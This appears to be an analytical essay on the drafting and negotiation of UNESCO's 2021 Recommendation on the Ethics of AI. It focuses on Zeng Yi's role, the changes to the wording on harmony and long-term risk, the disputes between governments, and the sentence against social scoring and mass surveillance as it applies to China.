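# Zeng Yi and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

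## The Recommendation, its drafters and Zeng Yi's two roles

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* is an international standard for how governments, companies and others develop, use and regulate AI. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All 193 of its member states agreed to the text, and their assembly, the General Conference, adopted it on 23 November 2021. States have no legal duty to follow it.

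Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked on the Recommendation in two roles. In 2020 he was one of the 24 experts who wrote the first drafts. In 2021, according to the research centre he directs, he represented China in the negotiation between governments. The drafts do not name individual authors for their contents, so any account of his share has to begin with who controlled the text at each stage and in what capacity he took part.

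### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO sets standards through conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which need no ratification. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document the experts received before they started work, explains that in a recommendation the General Conference "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them by whatever laws or other steps suit their constitutional practice. States then report on what they have done, generally every four years.

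Under the constitution printed in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), each state must still submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. A government that did nothing more would break no obligation created by the Recommendation, though many of its passages repeat human rights law that already binds states. Adopting a recommendation takes a simple majority, while a convention needs two thirds.

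The text has three layers. At the top are four values, which serve as general ideals:

- respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity;
- a flourishing environment and ecosystems;
- diversity and inclusiveness;
- living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

Ten principles then make the values more concrete:

- Proportionality and do no harm: the use of AI should go no further than a legitimate aim requires. The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance stands under this heading.
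- Safety and security: AI actors should prevent both accidental harm and openings for attack.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: the benefits should reach everyone, and there should be a remedy for biased algorithmic decisions.
- Sustainability: assessment of AI's human, social, economic and environmental effects should be continuous.
- Right to privacy, and data protection.
- Human oversight and determination: responsibility must always lie with a person or an existing legal entity, and as a rule humans keep decisions about life and death.
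- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision, and should be able to ask for the reasons.
- Responsibility and accountability, with audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers.
- Awareness and literacy, meaning public education about AI and data.
- Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration: states may regulate data within their territory, and groups outside government should have a part in governing AI.

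The third layer consists of eleven policy areas that turn the principles into actions for governments. The first is ethical impact assessment, a structured review of a particular AI system's benefits and harms. The other ten include data policy, gender, culture, education, labour and health.

The drafters described AI systems as ones that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". They chose not to adopt a single definition of AI because any definition would become outdated. They covered the whole life of a system, from research to dismantling. They also accepted that the principles can conflict. When they do, the particular case must be assessed, and any limit on human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

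### How the text was made

The Recommendation grew out of the work of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts that has advised UNESCO since 1998. In 2019 a COMEST working group produced a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The study treated issues in UNESCO's fields (culture, education, science and communication) as central, and also covered peace, sustainability, gender equality and the challenges specific to Africa. COMEST also proposed twelve general principles for a possible recommendation. In November 2019 the General Conference, using the study as its technical basis, decided that the Director-General should prepare a recommendation for its next session, two years later.

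Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General, appointed the 24 members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic. The trade magazine IEN Europe gave 20 to 24 April as the dates of their first meeting, and the deadline for a finished draft in the working document was the end of that month.

The group started from a working document dated 10 April, which proposed three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. These correspond closely to three of the four values that governments adopted. The document also listed COMEST's twelve principles, six of which appear in the titles of the adopted principles: transparency, explainability, responsibility, accountability, sustainability, and awareness and literacy. Much of the outline therefore predates the group, so no member can be credited with a heading just because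 it appears in the group's draft. The remaining adopted value, living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, has no counterpart among the three proposed values, although COMEST had named peace as a theme.

The group wrote its first text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), in about six weeks. It is dated 15 May and is called the May 2020 version here.

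Public consultation followed from June to August. According to the cover of the revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it drew more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops for citizens and other interested groups. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments on the text. The UN system also sent in a joint contribution. UNESCO led the drafting of that contribution, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics*, so it was helping to write advice to a group that its own staff supported.

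The experts worked through all this between August and early September. Their revised text, the September 2020 draft, is dated 7 September, and others took over the drafting after that.

According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), governments had until 31 December 2020 to comment on the draft, and 48 member states and two observers did so. Their comments included concrete proposals for rewording. UNESCO's secretariat, its permanent staff, spent January and February 2021 incorporating the comments, so the text that governments considered in April was the staff's revision of the experts' draft.

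The intergovernmental meeting, where member states formally negotiated the text, took place online in two sessions. About 300 participants represented 102 member states, and the 49 observers included the United States, which was not then a member. The first session, from 26 to 30 April, got through only a very small part of the text, so delegates held informal consultations before the second. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries held 12 days of talks, lasting more than 40 hours in total, and discussed over 300 amendments. The consultations had no power to make decisions, but the second session, from 21 to 25 June, approved most of their results paragraph by paragraph. The meeting produced UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June and referred to here as the June 2021 text. It went to the General Conference in November.

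### The 24 experts

UNESCO considered geographical balance when choosing the members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group, who had varied professional backgrounds. The chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who leads a research group on AI ethics. Her CV, in the IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020), also lists her as a member from 2020 of COMEST, the body that had done the preparatory work. Edson Prestes works at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, and the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE announced his appointment in IEEE RAS's *Member in the News*. Amandeep Singh Gill of India had run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, according to India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics*.

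The drafters were instructed to write collectively. In Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, Ruttkamp-Bloem, the group's chair, described the main task of its bureau, or steering committee, as finding ways to include every member's contribution. She also said she was not yet free to name the issues under discussion. It is hard to trace a sentence of the Recommendation to one person because the members were supposed to merge their contributions and did so out of public view.

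UNESCO called these people independent experts in a fairly narrow sense. According to the working document, they were free to decide the content and structure of their draft, while governments would agree the final text. The Director-General appointed the experts, whereas member states nominated the delegates to the intergovernmental meeting. The passages on the group's tasks contain no rule about members holding other posts or working for a government afterwards, so independence in this sense did not rule out ties to their governments.

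### Zeng Yi as expert and as delegate

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a later list that also includes Ruttkamp-Bloem, describes Zeng as a professor and the director of a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In May 2019 he was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, an early Chinese statement on AI ethics, which made him an obvious candidate for a drafting group. *Advisory and Working Groups*, on the website of his laboratory's software project, BrainCog, lists his official posts. He joined the Ministry of Science and Technology's national committee on AI governance in 2019. In 2020, the year of his UNESCO appointment, he became a board member of the AI committee of China's national commission on science and technology ethics, and a consultation expert for the National Commission of the People's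 Republic of China for UNESCO.

That last post is the most relevant to his independence. National commissions link a country's institutions with UNESCO, and under UNESCO's constitution a government consults its commission, where it has one, before choosing delegates to the General Conference. Zeng was therefore advising the Chinese side of the relationship in the same year he was drafting for the Director-General, which the group's mandate did not forbid.

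There is less evidence for his second role. *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* comes from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. After describing his place among the 24 experts, it adds that he later contributed to "the intergovernmental consultation process as a representative of China". The centre should know what its director did, and his other posts make the claim plausible, but the document gives no dates and no account of what he argued for. The rapporteur's report for UNESCO cannot settle whether he represented China, because it identifies speakers by country and has no list of delegates. For the same reason, it does not show whether any of the other 23 experts also sat in a national delegation.

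If the centre is right, Zeng formally held both roles at once. Engineering News reported that the experts were appointed for 24 months from March 2020, so their terms covered both sessions of the negotiation. The group had finished drafting by then, but Zeng would still have been a member when he spoke for China.

There is a decent case for letting one person do both jobs. Delegates had to deal with hundreds of amendments in a few weeks, often to passages whose origin they did not know. The British delegation, for example, asked what a paragraph on human interconnectedness was based on. Someone who had taken part in the drafting could explain why a phrase was there and what problems removing it would cause. Governments would also be more likely to apply a text that one of their own advisers knew from helping to draft it.

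A delegate, by contrast, represents his government. He may have to argue for changes to sentences he helped to write, or defend as his country's position something he first proposed as a scholar, and an outsider cannot tell which he is doing. The delegate's role can also affect the earlier drafting, because an expert who expects to represent his government the next year has a reason to avoid writing anything it would dislike. There is no evidence that Zeng did this, but without a record of the group's discussions it cannot be ruled out.

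The benefits did not depend on Zeng holding both roles. When some states worried that a paragraph of the preamble might let ethics displace human rights law, the chair of the group's bureau explained to the intergovernmental meeting what the experts had intended. She spoke as chair of the group, not for any state. Zeng could have shared his knowledge of the drafts with the delegates in the same way. By his centre's account, he shared it through the Chinese delegation, so his part in the 2021 changes is much harder to separate from China's than his part in the 2020 drafts is.

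## Harmony and long-term risk: what can be traced to Zeng Yi and other Chinese experts

The Ad Hoc Expert Group drafted collectively, so evidence of Zeng's influence has to come mostly from the wording. The relevant questions are what the group added to the material it received, whose earlier work the additions resemble, and who else could have supplied them. Three passages in the May 2020 version suggest his influence. The preamble names the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, whose drafting he led. One of the values is "Living in harmony". The principle on safety includes a request for research on the risks of "long-term AI".

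### The principles named in the preamble

The preambles of both 2020 drafts list AI ethics frameworks from outside government. The May draft lists six, including the Montreal Declaration, IEEE's work on ethical design and the tenets of the industry-backed Partnership on AI. The experts added a seventh in the September draft, the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles are the only Chinese entry in both lists.

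The harmonious principles were not an obvious choice. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020, Zeng counted at least 76 proposals for AI principles worldwide. UNESCO's list does not include the Beijing AI Principles, which leading Chinese universities had backed. The working document that UNESCO gave the experts included only the Montreal, Toronto and Asilomar declarations, and its only Chinese government source was the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. Somebody who knew the harmonious principles probably proposed them, and Zeng is the obvious candidate, which makes their inclusion the clearest sign of his influence in the 2020 drafts.

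The mention shows that the group knew Zeng's work, but not that it used it. The drafters gave only the title and quoted nothing from the principles. Zeng explained the name in his slides, where he set "Harmonious AI" beside labels such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered" AI and described it as "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis". By symbiosis he meant humans and AI living together, with AI possibly becoming a partner and not only a tool. He also looked ahead to conscious, superintelligent beings that might develop from machines, from humans, or from both.

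On 24 June 2021 governments removed the list from the preamble. According to the rapporteur's report for UNESCO, delegates wanted to avoid long lists, which are hard to complete and soon go out of date. They moved this one and two others to an annex of the report, as a record of what the experts had worked from. The annex includes the other six frameworks from the September draft, but not Zeng's. The wish to avoid long lists doesn't explain this omission, and the rapporteur gives no reason for it.

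The name therefore disappeared between 7 September 2020 and 24 June 2021. In March 2021 governments received a text that UNESCO's staff had revised, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). The name was deleted either in that revision or in the negotiation that followed. A deliberate deletion is more likely than an accident, because somebody edited the lists with some care, adding entries such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. A government may have objected to the Chinese entry, or an editor may have thought it too obscure to list with the others. The rapporteur's report does not support either explanation over the other.

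### From harmony to peaceful and just societies

UNESCO's staff had proposed three values to the experts, and harmony was not among them. The group added it in the spring of 2020, before the public consultation. The main changes after that were these:

| | May 2020 version (paragraphs 14–15) | September 2020 draft (paragraphs 22–24) | June 2021 text (paragraphs 22–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
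| Who is interconnected | "all humans" | "all living creatures", with each other and with nature | as in September |
| The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | "diminished when others are diminished in any way" | as in May | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
| Relations to aim for | no "conflict and violence" | "consensus with others and harmony with the natural environment" | "care for others and the natural environment" |
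| What AI should not threaten | "harmonious coexistence" of humans and nature | "harmonious coexistence", now including "non-humans" | "coexistence", with no adjective |
| Collective and individual | harm to "humankind as a collective" | as in May | collective clause gone; "freedom and autonomous decision-making" added |

The experts kept harmony when they cut their list of values from six to four, dropping trustworthiness as a separate value. UN agencies had advised them in August 2020 to shorten the list, as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) records. The agencies also asked for alignment with a UN roadmap calling for AI that "promotes peace", which is probably where the words "and peace" came from. They recommended more attention to solidarity, and in September the experts wrote of an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond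 of solidarity", a phrase still in UNESCO's June 2021 text.

The word "harmony" was dropped from paragraphs 22 to 24. Governments probably settled these paragraphs in April 2021, since their later consultations began at paragraph 26 and the rapporteur does not list these three among those left open. Some of the rewording may be the secretariat's. The changes also removed "consensus" and references to the collective, and added justice, human rights and individual freedom. The rapporteur gives no reason, but the political history of "harmony" may be one. Hu Jintao's government made a "harmonious society" an official goal in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users took to calling censorship "harmonizing". A delegate who knew this might well have wanted the same paragraph to mention freedom.

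The June 2021 text keeps much of the content without the word "harmony", including the greater whole, the bond of solidarity, the connection between all living creatures and the warning against turning groups against each other.

### Confucian harmony, conformity and Ubuntu

In the Confucian tradition, harmony (*he*) is a relation between things that remain different. An ancient Chinese commentary compares it to a soup, in which a cook balances several ingredients so that each improves the others, while adding water to water gives no flavour. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that the exemplary person seeks harmony, not sameness. A minister contributes to harmony by pointing out what is wrong with his ruler's plan rather than repeating the ruler's opinion.

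In his slides, Zeng worded the Confucian maxim as "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" The maxim rejects conformity, which removes the differences that harmony needs. Zeng extended harmony from the self, the family and governments to relations between countries and between humans and AI. He also included the Japanese idea of *wa*, which his slide describes as a peaceful unity and conformity within a group whose members put the community before their personal interests. The two ideas do not entirely agree, because *wa* as described involves some of the conformity that the maxim rejects.

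Confucian harmony concerns how different people should relate to one another, while Ubuntu is the view that a human being becomes a person through other human beings. If an official humiliates a citizen, a Confucian can say that the official has failed in his role and damaged the relation between them. On the Ubuntu view, the official has also damaged his own humanity, because it depends on recognising the citizen's.

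The sentence about the greater whole comes from Ubuntu. Zeng's slide on Ubuntu reproduces a well-known passage by Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, about a person who belongs to a greater whole and is "diminished when others are humiliated or diminished". Paragraph 14 of the May 2020 version closely reworks this passage, but describes the whole as diminished instead of the person.

### Did Zeng shape the value?

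The argument that he did can be put in four steps:

1. The value was new. It was not in the working document, and it was in the group's text before outsiders commented.
2. Zeng had already made harmony central to his work on AI ethics.
3. The group knew that work, because it named his principles in the preamble.
4. No other member, and no other source, was as likely to have supplied the idea.

If all of this is right, Zeng is the most likely source of the value. There is good evidence that the value was new, that he was already interested in harmony, and that the group knew his principles. But the claim that nobody else was as likely to supply the idea is not well supported.

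The British delegation asked about the source of paragraph 23. The answer in the rapporteur's report for UNESCO was that Ubuntu had inspired it, with references to three African scholars. Ruttkamp-Bloem, the group's chair, was South African. The answer covers only paragraph 23, so it doesn't show who chose the heading. But the heading need not have come from a Chinese source either. Tutu called social harmony the greatest good, and the UN's own Sustainable Development Goals include lifestyles "in harmony with nature".

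Neither of the 2020 drafts includes Zeng's term "symbiosis" or the idea of harmony between humans and AI, the most distinctive part of his view. UNESCO's harmony is among people, other living things and nature, and AI is something that might help or disturb them. The paragraphs on harmony also leave out the Confucian point about keeping differences, which the experts covered under diversity.

His slides support the argument a little, because they show that he regarded Confucian harmony and Ubuntu as related. He could easily have supported putting a Chinese-sounding title above an African paragraph, and a drafting group looking for common ground could easily have chosen that combination. But he presented the slides six months after the May 2020 version, and they do not mention UNESCO. He may have taken the Ubuntu passage from the group's discussions rather than contributed it.

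On balance, the evidence suggests that the value's substance came from Ubuntu and that Zeng may have proposed or supported its name. Testimony from a member of the group about who suggested the name would be stronger evidence than any comparison of wording.

### Research on long-term risk

The resemblance to Zeng's earlier work is closer here. Paragraph 40 of UNESCO's May 2020 version gives governments the leading role in AI safety and calls for continuous support for "strategic research" on the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". The experts did not define long-term AI, but the context suggests systems far more capable than those of 2020.

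The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, of which Zeng was the lead drafter, consist of 15 short principles. Seven concern research and development:

- doing good;
- serving humanity;
- responsibility;
- control of risks;
- ethical design;
- diversity and inclusiveness;
- openness and sharing.

Three concern use: using AI wisely and properly, informed consent, and education and training. The remaining five, on governance, cover employment, "harmony and cooperation", adaptation of the rules over time, detailed guidance for particular fields, and long-term planning. Harmony in this document mainly means cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions, partly to avoid a harmful race in AI.

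The principle on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence (human abilities extended by machines), artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and superintelligence (AI with abilities well beyond a human's). It also calls for strategic designs to keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

Both passages combine continuous research, potential risks, a strategic approach and several possible kinds of future AI. UNESCO's odd phrase about "different approaches" also makes sense as a summary of the Beijing list, which Zeng repeated in his November slides. The safety principles that UNESCO's staff had collected for the experts contain nothing on research into future systems, so the group added the clause itself.

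The reference to catastrophe may have come from the Asilomar AI Principles, which say that people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks. The Beijing principle on long-term planning does not use the word. The Asilomar principles were among the declarations in the experts' working document, so any member could have drawn on them. Even so, the evidence of Zeng's influence is better here than for the value of harmony, because the similarity extends to the structure of a whole sentence and no official account names a different source.

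The clause lasted less than four months in that form. In UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the safety principle, now paragraph 27, no longer mentions long-term AI or catastrophe. A sentence about "privacy-protective data access frameworks" for training AI on good data replaced that reference. The experts took the sentence almost word for word from paragraph 22 of the comments by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination.

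The experts brought safety research back in paragraph 64, in the policy area on governance, which asked governments for lasting support for "strategic research" into possible problems with the safety and security of AI. The clause keeps recognisable language from paragraph 40 but drops the references to the future and to catastrophe, so a government could satisfy it by paying for research on faults in existing products. UNESCO's June 2021 text extends the duty to businesses and otherwise leaves the clause unchanged.

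The experts, not governments, weakened the text, and Zeng was a member of the group at the time. He may have agreed to the change, been in a minority, or thought the general wording broad enough. The UN agencies had complained that several concepts in the May text were unclear and hard to translate. They did not single out "long-term AI", but the term was undefined and open to the same criticism.

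One other passage about the distant future did survive. The May 2020 version includes a remark that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", followed by a note that this was not yet the case. In September the experts replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and removed the note, and governments kept the revised wording. Conscious machines are a theme of Zeng's slides, but many philosophers also write about them, so the passage is weak evidence of who drafted it.

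### Other Chinese contributions

The Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education is one document with a Chinese connection that was definitely used in preparing the Recommendation. UNESCO's staff drew on it for their table of possible policies, taking suggestions on subjects such as support for teachers, lifelong learning and the transparent use of education data. Its name is not evidence that Chinese experts wrote it, because it came out of an international conference held with UNESCO in Beijing in 2019.

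The September 2020 draft has more about children than the May version. The UN agencies' comments explain the addition better than Zeng's influence does, although his slides include a set of Beijing principles on AI for children. The agencies had asked for more on children, whom they described as growing up in a world increasingly mediated by machines. The experts then wrote that AI was creating "a new context for children and young people to grow up in".

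The main documents are too general to trace any contribution to other Chinese experts or institutions. COMEST submitted its twelve principles as a collective proposal, and UNESCO's published figures for the 2020 consultation are not broken down by country.

The rapporteur's report for UNESCO names Britain, Iran, Japan, Morocco, Poland, Russia and Singapore as having made a particular request, comment or reservation during the negotiation, but not China. Delegations could ask the rapporteur to record their concerns, and several did so more than once, so China apparently did not ask to have a concern recorded about the loss of either "harmony" or Zeng's principles. It may still have argued for them in the meetings, because many of the report's summaries refer only to "some" or "a few" member states.

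## What governments disputed, and the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance

Governments did most of their bargaining in informal consultations before the June 2021 session. The session had about eight minutes for each of the 300-odd amendments to 108 paragraphs. According to the rapporteur's report for UNESCO, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, who chaired the meeting, kept up this pace by excluding amendments about style, points already debated and late proposals. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, nevertheless describes intense negotiation over every detail of the document.

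Russia and Iran made most of the objections that the rapporteur attributes to a named state. They usually lost, although both got some words added.

### Ethics, law and human rights

In the preamble of UNESCO's September 2020 draft, the experts wrote that ethical principles can "powerfully shape" legal norms and offer guidance where the law is unclear or does not yet exist. Some governments wanted ethics to supplement existing law, not replace or shape it. They worried that readers might think human rights were unfit for the age of AI and turn to ethics as a substitute. Many other governments replied that their proposed amendments would completely change the paragraph's meaning.

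Human rights groups shared the worry. In April 2021, Global Partners Digital (GPD), a London organisation that followed the negotiation, argued in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* that some governments would use ethics to avoid their legal duties. Most of the harms that AI can do, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, already fall under human rights law, which has a worldwide standing that no new set of ethical values could match. The argument for ethics was that AI also raises questions the law does not yet cover.

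The compromise wording in UNESCO's June 2021 text is softer, stating that ethical principles "can help develop and implement" policies and legal norms. Delegates insisted that human rights law remain the most important source. In a second commentary in August 2021, GPD judged that the final text mostly treated ethics as a supplement to human rights.

Some states also objected to the experts' statement that ethical standards and international law could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms". They said that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise these norms, and that a variety of national rules might allow for improvement. Governments settled on "developing AI-related norms", and Russia recorded a reservation because it thought even this premature.

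Paragraph 65 concerns the balance between human rights and social diversity. Iran and Russia wanted to delete its reference to the "precedence of human rights". Russia also wanted to delete the phrase "local customs and religious traditions". The other delegations regarded the paragraph as a delicate compromise and kept both phrases.

The September draft named sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should suffer discrimination, but the June 2021 text names neither. Its list, which began in a working group at the April session, ends with "any other grounds", so each government can decide whether to read it as covering gay and transgender people. The rapporteur gives no reason for the omission. Russia later objected to the term "gender diversity" in another paragraph, saying that not all countries recognise the concept, but the other countries kept it.

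### Privacy, information and legal personality

Delegates also argued over which protections to call rights. Some wanted to limit the term to rights in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The delegates agreed to keep calling privacy a right, but removed the word from passages about access to information and about being told when an algorithm is being used. Britain and Singapore would have preferred the Universal Declaration's wording on privacy, which protects people against "arbitrary interference". That wording is narrower, because a government can argue that a particular interference is not arbitrary.

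Paragraph 38 no longer states a right. In September 2020, people had "the right to be aware" that a decision rested on an algorithm, while in the June 2021 text they "should be fully informed" of it. But the new paragraph goes further in practice. People should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. Iran wanted states informed as well as people, on grounds of national security. Paragraph 33 also lost the September draft's right to have one's personal data erased.

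Governments disagreed less about legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and answer for its debts. Paragraph 68 advises states not to give it to AI systems. If an AI system could be liable in its own name, the people who built or used it might escape responsibility. A strong majority kept the provision. Japan commented that there was no international consensus on the question and that it was important to keep later discussion possible.

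### Monitoring, sanctions and development

Russia's most detailed objections concerned UNESCO's role. Under the Recommendation, UNESCO is to develop a readiness assessment for countries and a method of ethical impact assessment for AI systems. Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request". It also argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's job, and that a long section on monitoring was premature for such a new subject. Many states disagreed, pointing out that UNESCO regularly develops methods and trains officials. They had already limited the readiness assessment to "interested Member States", and thought that was enough. The chair refused to take new amendments, so Russia reserved its position. Governments did accept Russia's proposal to say in the preamble that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

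Iran pressed for language against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning economic sanctions that states impose without the UN Security Council's authorization. It argued that sanctions hold back AI in the countries they target. Most states considered the subject outside UNESCO's mandate. When Iran raised it again in the June session, a few others supported it. As a compromise, the meeting offered to include the words "including through multilateralism" in a paragraph on cooperation.

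Iran had more success with the right to development, the claim that every people is entitled to take part in and benefit from economic and social progress. It said that AI's effect on development made the right especially important for poorer countries. At Iran's request, governments added a mention of the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development and a separate paragraph on the UN Charter to the preamble.

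### China's part in the negotiation

The rapporteur's silence about China is weak evidence that China was passive, because states the report doesn't name did a good deal. One state reopened the preamble in June to add a reference to "peace, security and stability", and the report identifies it only as "one Member State". The report also doesn't list the states that sent written comments in 2020 or reproduce their comments.

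The one account of what China did is in *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a study by the law professor Kettemann for the German UNESCO Commission. He writes that China repeatedly criticized certain human rights provisions during the negotiation, then joined the consensus, which observers found especially remarkable. He cites the German newspaper *Tagesspiegel* for the observers' reaction. The account is second-hand and does not specify the provisions, but where the rapporteur is silent, it suggests that China argued its case in the meetings and chose not to put its objections on record.

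If Zeng Yi represented China, as his research centre says, he belonged to a delegation that resisted some of the human rights language. There is no evidence of whether he spoke about that language or agreed with his government's position on it.

### Where the sentence on scoring and surveillance came from

Paragraph 26 of the June 2021 text includes the Recommendation's best-known sentence, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The experts did not write that sentence. Paragraph 26 of their September 2020 text set out three tests for choosing an AI method and ended by requiring that a human make the final decision in matters of life and death.

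The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance was probably added in the consultations before the June session. In April, GPD's commentary on the draft governments were about to negotiate quoted the experts' earlier ending about life and death, and did not mention scoring or surveillance. The April session left paragraph 26 and everything after it to the consultations. In August, GPD welcomed the sentence as an addition. It therefore most likely came from one of the 300 amendments, which would mean a government proposed it.

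The rapporteur does not identify which one. A member of the European Union is a reasonable guess, because on 21 April 2021, five days before the first session, the European Commission proposed an AI law that would prohibit social scoring by public authorities. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* notes that the EU proposal came first, and GPD remarked that the two texts fitted together well. But many governments had read the European proposal, and any of them could have borrowed from it.

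No state, including China, asked the rapporteur to record a reservation about the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance, though many people would read it as aimed at China. States could have even minor objections recorded. Russia, for example, asked for a note that "Ethical Impact Assessment" should be in lower case.

### What the sentence asks of a state

The Recommendation's wording is weaker than the UN News (2021) report that it "explicitly bans" the two uses. The drafters used "must" for firm duties, as in the statement that human rights "must be respected", but here they wrote "should not". The Recommendation addresses states both as users of AI and as regulators, so under this sentence a government should avoid these uses itself and stop companies from adopting them. Kettemann observes that only international pressure can get a state to honour such an ethical commitment.

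Some of what the sentence describes may already be unlawful under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the preamble mentions and which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the voluntary sentence matters more for China than for states bound by the treaty.

The Recommendation defines neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance". "Social scoring" could mean only a general mark that a government gives each citizen for good behaviour, or it could also include private credit ratings and the scores that some companies give their customers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a position between the two. It prohibits AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of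 proportion to what they did.

"Mass surveillance" usually means watching a whole population, or a large part of it, without suspecting anyone in particular. Governments seldom describe their own systems this way, and because the ban refers to "purposes", they can also claim that a system has a different purpose. A city can say its cameras exist to manage traffic or catch thieves, even if they record everyone who passes.

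The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance begins with "In particular" and follows the general tests, which require an AI method to suit a legitimate aim, be proportionate to it and respect human rights. The sentence could mean that these two uses always fail the tests, or it could give them as examples, in which case a government might argue that its own system passes. The first reading is better, because the tests already rule out disproportionate surveillance and a sentence that banned only that would add nothing.

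### Social credit and state surveillance in China

The charge of hypocrisy came within days of the adoption. Politico's article, which Monitaur (2021) summarises, was headlined "China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring". South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* described the guidelines as encouraging "quite the opposite" of what China had been doing. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) said, without naming a country, that the members included states known to use such surveillance against minorities and dissidents. According to Trivium China's *Isn't it AIronic* (2021), the English-language press generally scoffed.

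The charge is weaker on social credit than headlines make it seem. China has no national score for individuals. Its social credit system is a collection of official records, blacklists and local schemes. The best-known blacklist stops people who have disobeyed court judgments, often by not paying a debt, from buying plane tickets. Some cities have given residents points for good conduct. In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, calls the all-seeing score "more bogeyman than reality" and adds that other surveillance practices are more invasive. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, MERICS describes the system as the least digitised of China's technology-based monitoring programmes.

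Most of social credit falls outside the ban because a blacklist that officials compile by hand is not an AI system. Parts of it would come close to what the ban covers if AI did the rating. Someone who cannot fly because of an unpaid debt, for example, is penalized in a setting unrelated to the debt, which the EU's definition is partly meant to cover. MERICS also warns of disproportionate punishments. Social credit therefore conflicts with some of the reasons for the ban, but most of it does not violate the ban itself.

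The charge is much stronger on mass surveillance. The *Post* cites a count by the research firm Comparitech that put 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities in China, though the count does not show how many of the cameras use AI. Xinjiang is a clearer case, because almost any definition of mass surveillance would include the platform police have used there. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims.

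China's defenders could reply that the Recommendation's terms are undefined, which helps defend social credit but hardly helps defend China's practices in Xinjiang. They could also correctly say that the text is voluntary, so China has broken no legally enforceable promise. But critics complained that China's practice differs from what it had just endorsed. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible for the Recommendation, did not comment on China's compliance, and Monitaur connects this with the Recommendation being voluntary.

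The Chinese government has not published a reading of the sentence detailed enough to settle the matter, so its position has to be inferred from its laws and policies. It presents social credit as a way to enforce court judgments and build trust in business. Its data protection law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras and face recognition in public places where public security requires them, and restricts other uses of the images. The government is therefore claiming a legitimate purpose, but under the Recommendation the method should also be proportionate and respect human rights. Monitoring an entire ethnic group is disproportionate and violates human rights.

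Other governments have similar systems. The Dutch government combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, until a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 for violating privacy. London's police scan crowds with live facial recognition. The ban the EU proposed in 2021 on identifying people by their faces in public had exceptions. Xinjiang's system differs mainly in its larger size, what happens to the people it flags, and whether a court can stop it.

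### Emotion recognition in classrooms

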